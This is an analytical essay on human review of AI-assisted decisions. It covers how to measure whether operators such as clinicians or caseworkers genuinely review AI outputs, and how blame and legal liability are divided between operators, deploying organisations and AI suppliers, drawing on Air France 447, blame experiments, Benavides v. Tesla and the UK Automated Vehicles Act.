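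The effort it takes to disagree probably explains part of the difference. A clinician who dislikes a draft can type their own reply, as they would have done without the AI. In Case C, disagreeing with the model's recommendation takes much more work than agreeing. An agency could reduce this pressure by requiring a sentence of explanation for both choices. It could also hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a provisional view of the file. That would take longer, but the agency would learn how often caseworkers disagree with the recommendation when it hasn't influenced them.

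Green's criticism is strongest against laws that treat a reviewer's presence as proof of protection, and weaker as an argument for removing the reviewer. Caseworkers who catch a third of the model's errors are an unreliable safeguard, but they help the claimants whose cases they correct. The agency has to measure how many errors they catch so that it doesn't tell claimants, or assume itself, that they catch nearly all of them.

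### Time and edits

European organisations already have a legal reason to keep evidence of review. The GDPR makes whoever controls the data responsible for complying with its main principles and requires them to "be able to demonstrate compliance", as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case. The software in all three running cases could record how long the operator spent, what they changed, how often they disagreed and how much work they had, though each of these records can mislead.

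Logged time can show that someone didn't review a message more reliably than it can show that they did. In Case B, a log of twenty seconds for four paragraphs is strong evidence that the clinician didn't read them all, but a log of four minutes is much weaker evidence that they did, because they may have been answering the phone with the message open. A clinic could also raise its logged times by disabling the "send" button for the first minute, without clinicians necessarily reading more.

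The time a review needs also depends on what the reviewer already knows. Five minutes may be enough for a Nevada appeals referee who sat through the hearing, but not for a caseworker who has never seen the claimant's file. A single minimum time would be too strict for some reviewers and too lenient for others.

Edits show that somebody changed the text, but the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the changes mattered. The clinician in Case B changed the greeting, and software would log that message as edited. In the Dutch norovirus example, a one-word correction changed the medical advice. A draft may also need no changes, and a clinician who sends it after careful thought leaves the same record as one who sends it unread.

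If a clinic rewards a high edit rate, its staff can raise the rate with trivial edits, such as replacing "Hello" with "Hi". The clinic would learn more by separating changes of substance from changes of style, for example by logging whether a dose, a date or a recommendation changed. A colleague could then read a random sample of the unchanged messages and count the mistakes. The EU's standard for editorial review similarly doesn't count spelling corrections as a review.

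### Overrides and workload

An override rate means little until the agency knows how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and an independent check of a random sample suggests that 5% of them, or about 500, are wrong. If caseworkers overrule only 1% of recommendations, they can't have corrected more than 100 errors, even if every override was justified. They must have accepted at least 400 wrong recommendations.

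Without the independent check, the 1% override rate could equally mean that the model is excellent. Reviewers should decide the sampled cases without seeing the recommendation, or they may repeat the caseworkers' mistakes. A target for overrides would do more harm than good, because caseworkers who had to reach 5% could reverse recommendations at random, with the results described above.

The most direct test is to give caseworkers some files in which the recommendation is known to be wrong, and count how many errors they catch. If they missed all of just 20 planted errors, the agency could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind. The agency would have to stop decisions on the test files from reaching real claimants. It would also have to vary the errors, because caseworkers would look better than they are if they learned to recognise the test files or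 if the planted mistakes were obvious.

Utah's acne pilot tests how often physicians agree with the AI. Agreement is reassuring if the physicians reach their own view first. If they see the AI's prescription beforehand, automation bias would raise the agreement rate and help the company qualify for less review.

Workload records are the hardest of the four to explain away, because they show whether a proper review was possible. At five minutes per file, the caseworker in Case C can deal with 12 claims an hour. If the agency assigns 30 an hour, the workload record alone shows that not every claim was properly reviewed. In the soundboard dispute, a log of how many conversations each agent had open would have exposed the problem years earlier. Workload also reflects the deploying organisation's choices, whereas time and edits mostly reflect what the operator did.

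An organisation can still make its workload look lighter than it is. It might divide the number of cases by the number of people with permission to review them, including managers who never do. A monthly average could also hide a Monday when a clinician had 200 messages. The useful figure is the number of cases each person handled in each hour, along with their other duties at the time.

These records are much more convincing together. A clinic that could show manageable workloads, plausible reading times and a good result on planted errors would have strong grounds for telling patients that clinicians review its messages. Faking all three would be hard without falsifying the logs. Collecting the records also burdens the operators, because a log of every pause and edit is close surveillance, and the agent in Case A is already scored on call length. For most purposes, the clinic could report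 figures for whole teams and look at individual records only after a complaint.

A patient or claimant can't audit any of this, and an organisation publishing its own figures could choose the flattering ones. An independent inspector needs the right to see the logs and to run the planted-error test without warning. With that access, the inspector could check a clinic's claim of human review in a few days. New York's job seekers had only the employers' websites, and even trained students usually couldn't tell whether the law applied after half an hour of searching.

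## Who is blamed when a shared interaction goes wrong

A log can record that the clinician in Case B spent twenty seconds on the draft, but that doesn't settle whether the clinician, the clinic or the company that supplied the model should answer for wrong advice. A more detailed disclosure might help people hold responsible whoever had control, but it might also lead them to blame the operator, who is the easiest person to describe. If the claimant in Case C reads "A caseworker reviewed this decision", they learn about the caseworker but not that the agency allows five minutes per file.

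### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduces the term for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, while the technology keeps its good reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Pilots of this type of Airbus control the aircraft through a computer. The computer normally overrides any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when it flies too slowly with its wings at too steep an angle. If the computer loses information it needs, it hands primary control to the pilots and no longer prevents stalls.

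About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without a speed reading, so the pilots suddenly had control. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. The remedy for a stall is to point the nose down. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall occurs at 10, but the pilot raised the angle to 23. The other pilot tried to take over. Neither knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back, because the controls gave no physical sign of what the other pilot was doing.

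When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Lowering the nose was the right action, but each time a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The warning stopped again when a pilot took the wrong action. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators cited the crew's responses and training, as well as the feedback the crew got from the aircraft's systems. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN did not explain until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

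Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. The agent in Case A is in a similar position. They join when the software can't cope, two minutes into a conversation they haven't heard. If the call goes badly, the company could truthfully report that its software transferred it as designed.

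The pilots made a basic mistake, and in theory they could have recovered easily while the plane was still above 30,000 feet. But Elish argues that they got too much of the blame, which is harder to prove than that they got some of it. The article relies on a few famous accidents and examines public perceptions, mostly American, more than who pays.

It also includes a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. The public learned of the accidents slowly, after investigators had looked into the causes, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. As with the Therac-25 accidents, a wrong refusal in Case C may take months to come to light. But the caseworker had the file and could have found the mistake, so they would be easier to blame than the technicians.

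### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on how people divide blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the first and intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

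When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The table shows the difference on a 100-point scale.

| Study | People analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories about cars with two drivers | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | The same, with human and machine sharing control | 17.5 points |
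| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | Similar articles, with a representative US sample | 2.6 points |

The last study deserves the most weight because it had the largest and most representative sample. It found a statistically solid but tiny effect. On this evidence, people blame the human slightly more than the machine for the same kind of failure. The much larger gaps in the first two studies probably reflect mainly how online volunteers respond to stories with little detail.

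Another finding, which matters more for disclosure, is that people in the first study blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a human, although it had done the same thing each time. Its blame score was 68 with another machine, 57 with a human as the second driver and 53 with a human as the main driver. Having two drivers to divide the blame between can't alone explain the drop, since the all-machine car also had two. An organisation that adds a human monitor may therefore get less blame for its technology even if the monitor catches nothing. The last two studies had no all-machine car, so they don't show whether this effect also shrinks with a representative sample.

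The notice "a person supervised this call" would probably have the same effect as adding a human to the story. Awad and colleagues expected similar patterns with doctors and judges, but they tested only cars.

### Blame for people who work with AI

More recent experiments cover more than cars. In one part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a person or an AI gives instructions for making money by hacking bank accounts, and the other carries them out. The instructions are more complete in some versions than in others. When both had a medium amount of agency, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking, human or AI.

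In Case A the software suggests the line and the agent says it. If the finding holds there, a customer who gets a false answer about her fee will mostly blame the agent, even if the notice explains that software chose the words. The comparison is far from perfect, because anyone who hacks a bank account knows it is wrong, while the agent may not know the line is false. Still, it suggests that a role-by-role description isn't neutral, because the person it describes as speaking, sending or confirming may get more blame than their control justifies.

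Operators may also blame themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) uses a task close to Case C. Participants imagine assessing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI, then rate their own responsibility for an unfavourable outcome from 0 to 100. The hypothesis is that people hold themselves more responsible when their partner is an AI. If that is right, a caseworker could accept blame for the agency's choice of model before anyone accuses them. Agencies should be wary of treating this as evidence of fault.

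The recipient can also be blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors consider the fault of three parties: the person who used an AI, the victim, and the AI system together with its deployer. Disclosing the AI's involvement could affect how much fault jurors assign to each. If the message in Case B had carried an AI notice and the patient had still followed the message, a juror might think her careless. In many US states, a victim whose share of the fault exceeds about half recovers nothing, so a notice that moved a juror's estimate of her share from 45% to 55% could defeat her whole claim.

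### What the human is there to do

Whether the operator deserves the blame depends partly on the job they were given. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a person may have in an automated decision, and one person can have several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias |
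| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Make sure that the system doesn't treat people as mere data |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human |
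| Interface | Help other people deal with the system |

The power a person needs depends on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision only has to understand it. A person who is there only to absorb liability, whom Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", needs no power.

Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold an operator responsible if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". These conditions are a better test than whether the operator formally made the final decision. The caseworker in Case C has the power to overrule the model and has the file. They presumably have the judgement too, but five minutes may be too little time to use it. The agent in Case A can waive the fee only up to a fixed sum, and may not have the information to notice that a suggested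 line is wrong.

Michigan's experience shows why a disclosure should include more than the fact that a person was involved. The state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when the software acted alone, and 44% when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but review seems to have helped a great deal. Even so, a notice reading "an officer reviewed this finding" would have been true for many people the state wrongly accused. It would also have directed their anger at the officer, who hadn't chosen the software.

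The nine roles could make a role-by-role description more precise. "Reviewed by a caseworker" might mean that the caseworker looked for errors, or only that the agency wanted a name to put on the decision. If the agency had to specify which it meant, it would find the second awkward to admit.

### Percentages in Benavides v. Tesla

The law can deal with shared control by giving each party a percentage of the fault. A federal jury in Miami did this in August 2025, in a case about a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, which assists with steering and speed. According to Claims Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring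 Dillon Angulo.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing its total bill to about $243 million.

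Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists a brief in favor of throwing out the whole verdict. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

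Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The driver's larger share isn't a convincing reason on its own, because it only compares the driver's fault with Tesla's. A company could be responsible for a third of a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's stronger argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which depends on evidence about Tesla's own conduct.

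Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when the driver had also made a mistake. The 67% share fits that prediction and the $200 million doesn't, but one verdict isn't enough to confirm or refute it.

Percentages suit shared control because they allow fault to be divided instead of assigned entirely to one party. They are also slow and expensive to determine. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the companies and lawyers had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. A dispute over a broadband fee is too small to justify hiring expert witnesses to divide the fault. Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share can't replace the jury, because it doesn't show who was careless.

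### The line in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The other approach is to set a point at which responsibility passes from one party to another. The UK did this for cars in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which largely follows the recommendations of the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform. Under their scheme, summarised in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the person in the driving seat is no longer the driver when a feature that the authorities have approved as "self-driving" is switched on. That person becomes a "user-in-charge", whom the state can't prosecute for speeding, running a red light or other offences that arise from the driving. They must still insure the car and see that children wear seat belts.

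While a car is driving itself, responsibility for the driving moves from the user to the manufacturer or software developer that submitted the car for approval. A regulator can penalize that company if the car breaks traffic rules. The insurer compensates injured people directly, so they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The user becomes the driver again when they take control or when the time allowed for taking over runs out.

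The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission chose not to tie the law to the six SAE levels of driving automation. In their full report, they cite the SAE standard's own statement that no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level, whereas a court or regulator needs something it can verify. During the consultations, even people who worked in the field disagreed about what each level covered, and Level 3 was the most difficult.

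The commissions justify where they draw the line mainly by what people can realistically do. Someone who isn't watching the road can't be expected to deal with a burst tyre or a closed road, and may not hear an ambulance. A car should therefore count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring it. It may ask the user to take over, but the request must use light, sound and vibration, and give the user enough time to work out what is happening. If the user doesn't respond, the car must at least come to a stop.

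In one form of the moral crumple zone, a company tells people they can relax and then blames them for not paying attention. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on the human operator when no rule prevents it. Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and running the software had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The plea is understandable, since the driver had apparently been watching a television programme, but Elish had already questioned whether it was reasonable to expect anyone to do that job well.

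A sharp line between driver support and self-driving also has a drawback, because a driver whose car falls just short of the standard keeps all the legal duties of driving, however much the software does. The commissions knew this would tempt manufacturers to oversell their cars, so they recommended making it an offence to market driver support as self-driving. The label is therefore yes-or-no, but the authorities check it before anyone may use it.

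### Cases A and C under both approaches

Suppose that after the handover in Case A, the agent reads out a suggested line telling the customer she can leave without a fee. The line is wrong, and the company charges her €150. In Case C, suppose the model matches the claimant with another person's wage record, and the caseworker confirms the refusal without noticing the error.

The operator, the deploying organisation and the AI supplier control different things.

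| | Operator | Deploying organisation | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in Case A | Whether to depart from the line; a waiver up to a fixed sum | The fee rules, the scoring of agents and the choice of software | How the software interprets the call and composes a line |
| Control in Case C | Whether to check the record and overrule the model | The workload, the extra work of disagreeing and the choice of model | How the model matches records and reports doubtful matches |
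| Likely share of the fault | Small, unless the mistake was obvious | Usually the largest | Larger if the product was faulty and the supplier knew |
| Result of a line based on the handover or the final click | Everything after the handover in Case A, and everything in Case C | Oversight of the AI before the handover in Case A | The AI's design before the handover in Case A |

If fault were divided by percentage, a court might assign 10% to the agent in Case A, 60% to the company and 30% to the supplier. If each paid only its own share, the customer would have to collect €15 from the agent, €90 from the company and €45 from the supplier. Employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes at work, so she could collect the agent's share from the company too, for a total of €105. For the other €45 she would have to pursue a supplier whose name she may not know. In Case C percentages would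 be almost useless to the claimant at first, because the agency has to reconsider the whole refusal, whoever caused the mistake.

Assigning responsibility by who is speaking or who clicks works badly in both cases. A driver who takes over a car steers it, but the agent in Case A takes over only the talking while the software still chooses the words. In Case C the caseworker officially makes every decision, so they would always be held responsible, and the moral crumple zone would become law.

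The commissions' reasons for drawing the line are more useful here than where they drew it. If it's unrealistic to expect a person to catch the model's mistakes in five minutes, the agency should either give that person the means to catch them or take responsibility for the model's recommendation. For the agent in Case A, a fair handover would include a summary of the call and enough time to read it before speaking.

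The rule that somebody compensates the victim first and argues about fault later also carries over well. The deploying organisation is the best candidate to do this in both cases, because it chose the AI, sets the operator's working conditions and has a contract with the supplier, and the recipient already knows its name. Under this rule, the company would honour what the customer heard, as the tribunal in effect made Air Canada do for its chatbot, and the agency would correct the refusal and pay any arrears. Neither could answer a complaint by blaming the operator.

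A caseworker who had plenty of time and never opened the file could still face discipline. But the agency would have to show that the caseworker had the power, information, judgement and time to do better, and its own workload records would be part of the evidence.

The organisation-first default is less effective at holding suppliers liable. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products cause, and make victims less likely to recover anything. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. An organisation-first rule would protect recipients from the effect of those contracts, but a small clinic that had accepted a large supplier's standard terms might bear it instead. The law could give the clinic a right to recover the supplier's share, and prevent contracts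 from removing that right. Dividing responsibility by percentage would then be worth the effort, because both organisations can produce logs and pay lawyers.

### Disclosure as an admission or a shield

This default suggests handling disclosure and liability separately. A disclosure can have as many grades or roles as recipients find useful, because a slightly inaccurate one does limited harm. Liability needs a clear answer, at least for the recipient, who has to know whom to approach before anyone has worked out what happened. Britain already treats cars this way. Engineers can describe six levels of automation, but legal responsibility depends on whether an approved feature was driving.

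The objection is that lawyers will bring the disclosure into court anyway. Some will use it as an admission. If the clinic in Case B writes that a clinician "skimmed" the message, a harmed patient will quote that word. Others will use it as a defense. The clinic could argue that a patient who saw "AI-generated" should have asked a pharmacist, or that "reviewed by a clinician" makes the mistake the clinician's fault. Clinics in California can still try the second argument because the governor vetoed the bill that would have barred it.

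Tesla's public statements show that both uses are realistic. Elish notes that in 2015 Elon Musk said drivers using Tesla's Autosteer had to keep their hands on the wheel and couldn't abdicate responsibility. That statement helps the company blame the driver. But a 2016 Tesla video said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", which helps an injured person argue that the company encouraged drivers to rely on the car. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge mentioned the video in the opinion that let the *Benavides* case go to trial.

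The shield is the easier problem to solve, because a law could provide that no AI notice reduces what a recipient can claim. The court in Hamm has already rejected a beauty clinic's argument that consumers know not to rely on chatbots. Such a law would also prevent an AI notice from raising a victim's share of fault past the 50% limit that applies in many US states.

Admissions are a harder problem because organisations that fear making them will write vaguer notices. Legislators could keep the notices out of evidence, as many US states do with a doctor's expressions of sympathy. But the patient would then lose what may be her only proof that nobody read the advice properly. It would be better to let her use the notice but make the clinic's liability depend less on it. If the clinic has to compensate her for wrong advice whether or not anyone was careless, admitting that the clinician skimmed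 the draft adds little to what it owes. The admission could still lead to punitive damages or a regulator's penalty, so clinics would still have some reason to avoid it.

A duty to be truthful would have to cover the rest. The two law commissions faced a similar problem, since a regulator can't judge the safety of automated cars without information from the companies that make them. They recommended criminal offences for companies that mislead the regulator or withhold safety information, and wanted a senior individual to be responsible for the accuracy of what companies provide. Prosecution would be too severe for most misleading customer service notices, but a senior manager could still sign the organisation's account of how its reviews work, because a senior manager can change the workload and the operator can't.

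The account should include the conditions the operator worked under as well as what the operator did. In Case C it could read, "A caseworker with five minutes for your file confirmed the AI's recommendation. To disagree, they would have had to write new reasons." The claimant can then see that the agency, as well as the caseworker, had a part in the refusal.
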